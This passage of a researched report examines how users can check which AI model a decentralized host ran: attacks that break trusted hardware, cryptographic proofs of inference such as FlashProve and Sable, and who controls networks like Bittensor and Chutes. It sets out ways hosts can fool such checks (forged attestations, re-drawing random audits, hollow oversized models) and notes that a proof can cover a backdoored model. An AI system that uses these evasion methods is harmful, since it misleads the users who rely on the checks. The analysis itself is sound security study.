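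*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the WireTap work to servers with newer memory, including those that use Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. It reports that hobbyists could carry out the attack for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers took attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, then used them to run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass Nvidia's attestation. The attacker also needs control of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a host already has that on its own machine.

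The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* announcement (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in its existing processors. The weakness will therefore remain for as long as customers use these machines.

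Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with this secret can forge a report for any version of the chip's internal software, including versions that fix known faults. AMD issued a security brief on the first stage of the attack. It replied that the second stage needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploited a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. Customers can respond by rejecting first-generation processors. TEE.fail is harder to avoid because, according to Chuang and colleagues, it affects nearly all server TEEs on the market.

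The other attack, TDXRay, may let a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that developers of software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidance. A user would then have to trust that the inference program's developers had done so.

### When the host has the machine

Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose data centers have guards, cameras and biometric locks. An employee who attached equipment to a server would risk being noticed. Anthropic's design explicitly relies on its computing providers for physical security. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large models, also excludes physical attacks.

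In an open network, the host has physical access to the hardware and is also the party the TEE should protect the user from. Chutes calls its hosts "anonymous and permissionless" and builds its other defenses on the assumption that they may be hostile, but a TEE's guarantees don't hold against a host who physically tampers with the hardware.

 

Chuang and colleagues describe the same gap in many blockchain projects, which admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted machines. Chuang and colleagues could also use a stolen key to sign forged attestations on any processor, not just the one it came from, so one successful attack could supply many false hosts.

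If a host forges an attestation to run a cheaper model, the answers change, so statistical tests or recomputation may still catch it. But no audit of the answers will reveal a host that forges one to read prompts. Adding hosts doesn't keep prompts private either. The Ritual engineer points out that one honest host can expose a wrong answer when several run the same job, but every host that holds a secret is another place it can leak from.

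Some networks have responded by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published a scheme in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a given machine, though the tools for it had not shipped when the engineer wrote. Any hosting company could sign, not only the largest clouds, and the engineer considers a network permissionless if anyone can obtain such an endorsement. But somebody with a server at home would first have to persuade a recognized company to house it. Because companies could refuse, the network would again have gatekeepers, even if there were many.

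*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a host compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The host never has the key, so it couldn't read the prompt even by opening the machine in a laboratory. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains, found few projects that rely on it and noted its significant computational overhead. The encryption also doesn't by itself show which model the host ran.

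### Is it still trustless?

Xia and colleagues write that a TEE requires trusting one party, the manufacturer, and that this "sits uncomfortably" with the aim of minimizing trust. The manufacturer's certificates also determine which machines can produce a valid attestation, so a network that requires one lets Intel, AMD and Nvidia partly decide which machines can join. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell. If so, a government could secretly demand the keys and, with a cloud company's help, read protected data. The engineer calls this speculative, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out.

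The word "trustless" can be defended here because attestation gives the user a check that doesn't rely on the host's honesty. Cai and colleagues say this shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the manufacturer's integrity. A chip maker has no obvious reason to help one host save money on one customer's request, and proof that it had cheated would damage its whole business. Even Szabo aimed for simpler third parties rather than none at all. Developers who use TEEs to hold an AI agent's keys or to attest a content filter rely on the same reasoning.

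Both answers are defensible for a host that rents machines in a well-guarded data center and can't touch them. The user then depends on the chip maker and the data center, but not on the host. An unknown host that owns the server can break the TEE with $1,000 and some skill, so the user depends on the host being honest or lacking the money or skill. That arrangement isn't trustless even by the narrower definition.

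## Cryptographic proof that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a user check which model a host ran without relying on the host's hardware, on other hosts or on a deposit. The host sends the proof with its answer. If the committed weights did not produce that answer, the proof has a negligible chance of passing. In November 2026 two systems proved answers from models with 32 billion and 400 billion weights on a single graphics card. Both took dozens of times as much computing as running the model, so recomputation and TEEs still require much less computing.

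### The statement a host proves

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, r a random seed that the host did not choose, W the weights fixed by a public commitment, and y the answer. F is the complete procedure for turning these inputs into tokens. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the seed, the answer and the proof, but not the weights. Anyone can repeat the check at any later time.

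Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means the host sends one file and answers no further questions. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, such proofs are typically far smaller than the computation they verify, and checking them takes much less computation than repeating the work. A *zkSNARK* is also zero-knowledge, so a company can prove that its model produced an answer without revealing anything about the model's private weights.

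### Turning the model into whole numbers

A proof needs exact equations, which floating-point inference does not provide because its rounding varies. The designer therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding decision in advance. In Solberg's system, Sable, activations are 24-bit whole numbers, which the model rounds to 8 bits before each matrix product.

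The proof then uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, because the random checks described below work reliably only in such arithmetic. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. Wrapping could let a host cheat. If the prime were 101, 120 and 19 would count as equal, so a host could replace an intermediate result of 120 with 19 and every equation would still balance. The proof must therefore also show that no number is large enough to wrap. In Sable, for example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, which is below the prime.

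### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. A verifier who has both matrices can check their product with *Freivalds' check*, which multiplies each side of the equation by the same random list of numbers and compares the results. For two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. But Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a verifier who has only a commitment to the weights cannot do this multiplication.

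The *sumcheck* method reduces the verifier's task to learning one value that depends on all the weights. Suppose the host multiplies the weights (3, 5) by the activations (2, 4) and claims that the products add up to 26.

1. The host and verifier treat each pair as a straight line that passes through the first number at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The weights become 3 + 2t and the activations 2 + 2t.
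2. The host multiplies the two lines and sends the result, 6 + 10t + 4t².
3. The verifier evaluates this expression at t = 0 and t = 1. It gets 6 and 20, which add up to 26, as claimed.
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 7. The host's expression gives 272. The two lines give 17 and 16 at that point, and 17 × 16 is also 272.

If the host had claimed 27, it would have needed a different expression to pass step 3, such as 6 + 11t + 4t², which gives 279 instead of 272 at t = 7. Two different expressions of this kind agree for at most two values of t, and Sable picks t from about 2^124 possibilities.

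The method saves no work on a list of two numbers, but each round halves the list, so a list of 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds. A matrix product reduces to a single sum of this kind once the verifier chooses a random combination of rows and columns. At the end, the verifier needs one value for the weights (the 17 in the example) and one for the activations (the 16). The host shows that the 17 agrees with the committed weights. It then has to show that the 16 is the result of the previous step, and so on back to the prompt.

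In practice, no verifier is present to pick t. The host hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as t, a technique called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. If the host changes its expression to suit a particular t, the hash changes and so does t.

### Using tables for everything else

Some steps in a language model, such as the exponential function in attention, are not sums of products. The designer lists the inputs and outputs of these steps in a public table, and the host proves that each pair it used appears there. Tables also help with rounding. To divide 1,000 by 64 and drop the remainder, the host supplies the answer 15 and the remainder 40. The proof checks that 1,000 = 64 × 15 + 40, and a lookup confirms that 40 is between 0 and 63. Without that lookup, the host could claim 14 with a remainder of 104.

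One comparison can check a huge number of lookups. Suppose the host looked up the value 4 twice and 9 once. It adds up 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) for its lookups and 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) for the table rows it says it used. The two sums are equal for every Z. If the host had used 5, which is not in the table, 1/(Z − 5) would appear in only one sum, and the sums would almost certainly differ at a random Z.

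These counts also wrap around when they reach the prime, so a false value that the host used exactly that many times would count as zero. Running 16,384 tokens through Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups. Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of about a billion and counts each chunk separately.

### Committing to all the numbers

These checks work only if the host commits to its numbers before it learns the random points. It commits to the weights once and to the intermediate results for every proof. Sable uses a *Merkle tree*, which hashes small pieces of data, then hashes those hashes together until only one is left. The host can later reveal one piece and the few hashes that connect it to the final hash, whereas with a single hash of all the data, the verifier would need all the data to check it.

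A host could still escape detection if it changed a single number and the verifier never checked it. To prevent this, Sable first uses a *Reed–Solomon code* to encode each list of numbers as a list twice as long. Changing one number in the original list changes more than half of the longer one, so the verifier only needs to check a limited number of random positions. Solberg calculates that the proof's error is about 2^−103.

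### Proving speed

Ong and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, with one method then available, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days and checking the proof another 18. Other systems were already faster. zkLLM, from 2024, could prove an answer from a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and its proofs were only about 200 kilobytes (Gong, Liu and Li, *Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that proved an answer from GPT-2 in about 25 seconds. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) still estimated that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

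Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. Anthropic developed the research prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion weights but, as a *mixture of experts*, uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. It averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

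Its speed depends on proving 24 requests together. At 110 tokens per second, a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each takes nearly four minutes to prove, so a customer would get the answer long before the proof.

Sable's main test used Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its 32 billion weights for every token. Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight per token.

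| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Graphics card | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens proved per second | About 110 | About 44 |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
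| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two ratios use different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with fast commercial-style software reading a prompt. Reading a prompt is the most efficient kind of inference, so the ratio would be lower for a service that mostly writes long answers. Solberg compared Sable with a program written for its integer model. That program reads large batches of prompts 2.7 times more slowly than standard 8-bit software, so Sable's ratio would be higher if compared with the standard software.

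A startup called Attestable announced another system in August 2026. It reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says the company calls these figures "alpha results".

The two November systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a given stretch of text. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply with no measurable loss of speed, but by a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the host has cut short still passes. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and any random sampling from the agreed seed.

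Sable's design is the better fit for a network of strangers running open-weight models. Anyone with the published weights can recompute the commitment, so a user can check it without trusting the host. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model, but this matters little when the weights are already public. However, the host needs far more hardware to prove an answer than to produce it. Sable used up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a graphics card with 96 gigabytes.

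Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token answer at 6.4 cents. A BeeNet customer pays about 0.03 cents for that many output tokens, though the two figures may be for models of different sizes. Few people would pay about 200 times the price of an answer to confirm which model produced it, unless a lot depended on the answer.

In principle, a smart contract could check a proof and release the payment without an oracle. But proofs of 19 or 141 megabytes are too large to check this way on ledgers where recording even a short verdict can cost more than the answer. Solberg proposes replacing each proof with a smaller one showing that the verifier's check succeeded, but has built only part of that system.

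A proof also does nothing to keep a prompt private from the host.

### The model proved and the model served

The integer version of a model does not always choose the same token as the original. Anthropic compared FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick with the 16-bit model on two sets of text. The most likely next token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in the other. For Sable, the figure was 13.7% on Qwen2.5-32B, 17.6% on the newer Qwen3-32B and 11.3% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

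These small differences accumulate over a long answer. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match completely. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, in a test of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest host that served the ordinary model and tried to prove its answers afterward would therefore nearly always fail.

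A host can avoid this problem by serving the integer model itself. Solberg wrote a program for this that generated text slightly faster than standard 8-bit software for a single user, and at 79% of its speed for 32 users at once. The customer then receives exactly the model that the proof covers, but by the definition used for statistical tests, this is a different model from the one its developer released. It is even further from the original than an ordinary 8-bit copy. A standard 8-bit version of Qwen3-32B agreed with the original at 94.8% of positions, compared with 82.4% for Sable's integer version. A host that sold the integer version simply as "Qwen3-32B" would be substituting a model, even though it could prove that its answers came from the model it ran.

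The loss of quality is modest on Solberg's tests. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original, and it lost 0.6 percentage points on school mathematics problems. The Qwen3 versions lost 1.4 to 1.7 points on the same tests. Conversion can also change how a model writes. Sable's Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. More precise arithmetic would bring the converted models closer to the originals, but storing part of the attention calculation in 12 bits instead of 8 would add an estimated 30 to 68% to the proving time for Qwen2.5-32B and recover only about a third of the loss.

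Conversion can also go much more wrong. In an early experiment by Lim and Yong, the standard conversion tool cut an important set of activations to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. A host could still have committed to that version and proved its output. When the researchers kept about 24 bits instead, the integer model agreed with the original at nearly 85% of positions. They recommend publishing such an accuracy figure for each version, separately from any claim about the proof.

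FlashProve's looser standard, meant for replies from ordinary software, accepts a token that was not the integer model's first choice as long as the reply stays within set limits. But Ticong notes that passing this test does not establish how the host generated the text. TOPLOC has a similar weakness.

### Proving only a random sample

If a full proof takes too much computing power, a host can commit to the whole computation and prove only a few randomly chosen parts. Lim and Yong's method divides the model into chunks, each roughly half a layer. After the host commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next, a random draw selects which chunks it must prove. The host must always prove the chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, to tie the committed numbers to that exchange.

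For TinyLlama, an open-weight model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. For Llama 2 70B, which has 163 chunks, proving the two fixed chunks and three random ones took 21 minutes on a large server without a graphics card. A verifier could check the resulting 4.3-megabyte proof in 46 seconds without the weights.

If M chunks are open to selection, b of them are false and the draw selects s, the probability of catching the host is

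1 − C(M − b, s)/C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 161 chunks open to selection and three drawn, a single false chunk has a 1.9% chance of discovery. Drawing 20 raises this to 12.4%. If eight chunks are false, drawing 20 catches the host about two thirds of the time.

A sample this small works better against hosts that cut costs than against those that want to change an answer. A host that ran a cheaper model throughout would have few valid chunks, so checking three at random would probably expose it. A host that wanted to influence one important decision could falsify the numbers at a single point and do the rest of the work correctly. That would save almost nothing, but it might change the answer. Deposits can make up for the low chance of discovery, but by Lin and Zhang's inequality the host would need to stake about 54 times its potential gain.

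As in random audits, the order of the steps matters. If the host derives the random draw by hashing its own commitments, it can falsify a chunk, see which chunks the draw selects, and try again until the false one escapes. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. The random number must therefore come from the verifier or a public source after the host has registered its commitments, and each request must allow only one registration. A host whose false chunk is selected can still refuse to finish the proof, so the service must penalize missed deadlines.

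Song's FlashProve-Next lets a host run its usual floating-point software, record the intermediate results and later prove randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Each piece may differ from the exact result by up to a published rounding tolerance, so the host doesn't need an integer version of the model. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks exceeded the tolerance. The host's cryptographic commitment also covers the system prompt and the rule for choosing output tokens, so a company can prove that it used the agreed ones without revealing them.

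Under the default settings, a host can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song chose this threshold because the usual ways of saving money exceed it. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and quantizing all the matrix products made 68% of the work wrong by Song's simplest measure. A valid proof under these settings is therefore evidence that the company is not systematically selling a cheaper model. But it is not evidence that the requested model wrote any particular sentence, and a few changed words can reverse the meaning of an answer.

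A stricter threshold requires more checks. Song aims to keep a host's overall chance of success below 2^−40, even if the host makes up to 2^64 attempts. A host that gets half the work wrong passes a single random check half the time, so 105 checks are enough. The system runs that many on each of three kinds of sample.

| Largest share of cheating tolerated | Random checks per proof | Approximate cost relative to the default |
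|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song also describes an evasion tailored to the proof system that might skip about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt while registering as only about 4% wrong. The paper leaves this evasion out of scope as exotic and does not measure its effect on the answers. FlashProve-Next is at an earlier stage than FlashProve or Sable. Its main demonstration, with fewer checks than the default, took 450 seconds of graphics-card time on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights is still incomplete.

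### Proofs over hidden weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company keep its weights private, but the customer then can't see which weights the company has committed to. Gong and colleagues show how a company could exploit this to overstate the size of its model. The company declares a large model and commits to weights of the right number and arrangement, but chooses them so that only a much smaller model inside it affects the answers. It can then run only the smaller model and still truthfully prove that the declared model with the committed weights gives the same answers.

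Gong and colleagues stress that the mathematics of the proof remains sound. A proof shows that some weights matching the commitment produce the answer, but not how much computing the host did or whether the model needed to be so large. The researchers found explanations written for cryptocurrency users that give the opposite impression. A glossary from the hardware wallet maker Ledger says that the certificate contains the model's size and confirms "that a certain computation has been done".

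The practical harm depends on why the customer cares about size. Someone who tested the service and liked its answers will keep getting answers from the same committed model. A customer who pays by the number of weights would overpay, and a rule that applied only above a certain size could cover the wrong models. The company saves money only if it proves answers occasionally, such as when an auditor asks, because proving every answer from the declared model would cost far more than running it. The attack doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can inspect the weights and recompute the commitment.

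With any closed model, someone has to vouch that a commitment belongs to the advertised model. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party rather than from the service they want to check. An independent evaluator could test a model and publish the commitment alongside the results. Customers could then use the proofs to confirm that each answer came from the tested model, and would only have to trust the evaluator's publication.

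Users must also rely on the verifier, the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow version of the verifier. They did not verify the fast version this way, although the two versions agreed on every test. Anthropic warned that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code might not match exactly, according to Help Net Security. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights, and that the prototype does not prevent this.

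### Truth, safety and lawful use

A proof can show that a model produced an answer even when the answer is wrong. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B answered about 18% of the MMLU questions incorrectly, and a host could prove that the model produced those answers as easily as the correct ones. The same applies to invented quotations and faulty medical advice.

A valid proof also does not show that a model is safe. A host can commit to an uncensored or backdoored model and prove that it ran exactly that model. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help regulators enforce rules on which models a company may serve, but regulators would first have to decide which models to approve.

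Whether a use is lawful depends on facts outside the equation y = F(W, x, r), such as who sent the prompt and what they intend to do with the answer. The same letter asking for a bank transfer may be a legitimate invoice reminder or part of a fraud, and the proof would be identical in both cases.

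## What it means for a service to have no operator

A service can refuse fraudulent requests only if somebody decides which ones to refuse and can enforce that decision. A service has an operator if some party can refuse a request, change the service or stop it, and if a court or the public could oblige that party to act. An anonymous developer in an unknown country who can shut down a network does not meet the second condition, because nobody can make the developer do it. A company that has published a model's weights is easy to sue but does not meet the first, because it can no longer withdraw them.

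The power must also reach beyond one machine. The owner of one computer among thousands can switch it off, but another host will take the request. Counting machines or countries therefore doesn't show whether a service has an operator. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) makes a similar point about training models. It calls training "distributed" if it takes place at several sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" only if many parties contribute computers and nobody coordinates them. According to the paper, policy debates often confuse the two.

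### Control points from the weights to the user

Even without an operator, a service usually depends on people who could block or change part of it. The table lists these control points, roughly in the order a model passes through them to reach its users.

| Control point | Who controls it | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | The model's developer | Decline to publish | Recall copies |
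| Storage sites | Companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Delete the files | Delete copies elsewhere |
| Hosts | Machine owners and the cloud companies they rent from | Switch off their machines | Switch off anyone else's |
| Gateways, which pass requests to hosts | Usually companies | Drop a user, model or host | Stop users from reaching hosts another way |
| Websites and apps | Their owners and app stores | Turn away ordinary users | Turn away users with their own software |
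| Payments and tokens | Card processors, exchanges, large token holders | Cut hosts' income | Stop unpaid hosts |
| Software updates | Whoever can publish or impose them | Change the rules for machines that update | Change machines that can refuse the update |
| Governance votes | Token holders or a council | Approve or block changes | Act if the software ignores votes |
| Internet and chip suppliers | Network companies and chip makers | Disconnect machines, stop selling new ones | Take back chips already sold |

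Delphi Digital (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm, imagines a government using several of these at once. In its scenario, the United States bans companies from serving GLM-6, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Amazon, Google and Microsoft refuse to host it, OpenRouter and other gateways remove it, and GitHub and eventually Hugging Face delete it. Delphi argues that the ban would fail because thousands of copies would already exist and networks with no central authority would serve them.

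The copies would surely survive, but it is less clear how many people could use them. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a large model at scale still takes specialized chips, which are usually in data centers and are too expensive for most people. Whoever controls those chips can intervene. They add that a true peer-to-peer network might remove this point of control.

Engineers have made some progress toward that. When several machines each hold part of a model, every new token requires a pass through all of them, and each hop across the internet takes tens of milliseconds. Petals, an early system of this kind, produced about one token per second in 2022. Newer systems use speculative decoding, which can yield several tokens per pass. Delphi describes a demonstration by the project c0mpute, which ran a model with 744 billion weights on seven professional graphics cards in six US states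 at about 30 tokens per second. That is fast enough for one person to read along, but according to Delphi, the system still needs an outside test with many simultaneous users. A small group with expensive cards could probably keep a banned model running for itself. Serving the public would take far more machines, and their owners would be easier to find.

Gateways may have more influence in practice, because customers tend to arrive through them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what happened to Phala, a company that runs models in protected hardware. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. After his results came out, the gateway OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. OpenRouter doesn't own Phala's machines and couldn't have switched them off, but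 it had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and after November 11 it sent none.

Services linked to cryptocurrency are also still small. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens in one week of early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day. The seven providers' total is about 1% of that, although the two figures measure different things. One of the seven, Venice, handled about 87 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter alone, and Delphi describes it as centralized. The share of AI use with no operator is therefore probably much smaller than the share that involves a crypto token.

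### Bittensor: many participants and three keys

Bittensor is a network of separate markets called *subnets*, each for a particular AI task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 of them in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each, and put the market value of the network's token, TAO, at $3.4 billion. "Miners" do the work, so they are the hosts on a subnet that runs models. "Validators" score the miners' output. The network creates new TAO and gives 41% of a subnet's share to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner.

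The network weights each validator's score by its stake, the TAO locked behind it. It then takes the weighted median and pulls outlying scores toward it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of a subnet's stake. If the largest gives a miner a score of 0.2 and the other two give it 0.9, the median is 0.2, and the miner earns little. Whoever has more than half of the stake can therefore decide which miners' work is rated as good.

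*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated this power was, using daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it. Stake also predicted income better than quality did. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.5 and 0.8 in most subnets, while the correlation between validators' trust scores and reward was between 0.1 and 0.3.

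These figures probably make control look more concentrated than it was. Miners are paid for work and need less stake, so counting them alongside validators makes the distribution look more unequal. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Some subnets in the data have 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the 256 places a subnet has now, so the count must include many wallets whose owners had left. The top 1% of 10,000 wallets is 100 wallets, which could be a large share of those active at a given time. A validator's stake may also have been delegated by many people. On the other hand, one person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, which builds its own decentralized AI platform.

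Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the current concentration could be quite different. More recent evidence is patchy. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026), citing the company's own announcement, reports that Yuma had more than $200 million staked in September 2026. That is about 6% of TAO's total value in March, although the price has changed since then.

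According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, three key holders called the Triumvirate, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, control Bittensor's software. Any two of them can change the blockchain's software or pause it without a vote by token holders, so even a majority of the stake would not give anyone control. The foundation has not published their names. A separate body, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that write new blocks. Bittensor's own *Governance* documentation gives the same account of the keys and states that there is "no on-chain voting today". It also describes an earlier voting body, the senate, whose code developers have since removed.

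Bittensor's blockchain therefore has an operator by the operator test. A court might not know which three employees hold the keys, but it could address an order to the foundation that employs them. The key holders can pause the blockchain, which would stop the records and payments of all 128 subnets, but they have no obvious way to refuse a single prompt. Any power to do that would lie with the businesses that run individual subnets.

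Bittensor plans to replace this arrangement. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a change would go through the following steps.

1. One of at most 20 selected proposers submits it.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favor move the proposal forward, while two against, or a failure to decide in time, reject it.
3. Up to 32 reviewers, drawn from the largest stakeholders and the owners of the most valuable subnets, then have one to two days to object. If at least 51% vote against the proposal, it fails. If 75% vote in favor, it takes effect at once.
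4. If neither happens, the proposal takes effect when the time runs out.

The three key holders could no longer change the network by themselves, but they could still block any change. A full panel of reviewers would need 17 objections within two days to stop a change the Triumvirate wanted. The second vote adds no check until somebody fills the reviewers' seats. Blockworks reports that co-founder Jacob Steeves has set a target of full decentralization by about December 2027.

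### The charge of "decentralization theatre"

In April 2026 one of Bittensor's most prominent developers left the network over this question. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, accused Steeves of keeping effective control of the Triumvirate and using his position to punish the company. Dare said Steeves had suspended the new TAO going to Covenant's subnets, restricted its moderators and sold tokens to pressure the company.

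Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which he said were not running, and this had changed their income just as any other holder's sale would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

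The published documents support Dare's complaint about the structure, since a network with three keys and no vote is very far from one that nobody controls. They don't show that Steeves controls the keys. His defense also reveals a form of control that requires no keys or other special privileges. If a subnet's income depends on how much TAO people stake in it, a large holder can reduce that income by selling.

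Critics of other networks often make the same argument, that decentralization is an illusion because a few people always turn out to be in charge. This is reasonable to expect of a young network, whose software needs frequent repairs. Somebody must be able to make them quickly, and that person can usually make other changes too. De Filippi and colleagues found that Bitcoin depended on a few people in the same way when its ledger split in 2013. But the argument doesn't show that every service has an operator, and it is weakest for simple software that people can run without updates, payments or votes.

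### Chutes: a company on an open network

Chutes runs one of Bittensor's subnets and sells inference to the public. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*, a largely promotional interview, credits it with 400,000 users and more than 9.1 trillion tokens processed. Chutes has a known operator. Under terms updated on November 1, users contract with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation (Chutes, 2026). The company can close accounts, withdraw any model at any time and remove code that users have uploaded. It bars users under 18 and anyone who hides their location to get around a regional restriction. It reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as US law requires.

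The company has also used its control over access for ordinary business reasons. Chutes' *Community Announcement* (2026) explains a change the company made in February to relieve overloaded machines and improve the service for paying customers.

Some requests to Chutes may never reach Bittensor's hosts. Chutes's terms distinguish models that run in protected hardware on the network from "Standard Models", which an outside company may serve on its own machines, possibly in Asia. That company may filter prompts or require Chutes to suspend a user. A customer who picks a Standard Model because Chutes is "decentralized" might therefore be using a conventional cloud service, where both Chutes and the outside company can refuse the request.

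Bittensor and Chutes each have an operator, and neither operator fully controls the other's business. Chutes accepts card payments through Stripe as well as TAO, so if the Triumvirate paused the blockchain, Chutes could presumably continue to serve its customers for a while, but the hosts on Bittensor would stop earning new TAO. If Chutes shut down, Bittensor would keep running.

### Other networks, and a proposal for handing over power

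Petals had fewer control points than Bittensor because it had no token and no payments. According to Delphi, each participant held a few layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and passed the intermediate results on to the next machine. Answering a request took several hosts, and any of them could block it by declining to pass the results on. The hosts may also have been able to learn what they were processing. Delphi cites research from 2025 that reconstructed prompts from such intermediate results with more than 90% accuracy.

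MeshLLM, a newer system introduced by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, comes closest to having no operator. Its machines find each other through Nostr, an open messaging protocol, and it has no central servers or token. Contributors connected to Dorsey's payments company, Block, write the software, but its license lets anyone publish a different version. If those contributors released an update that blocked certain requests, hosts could ignore it.

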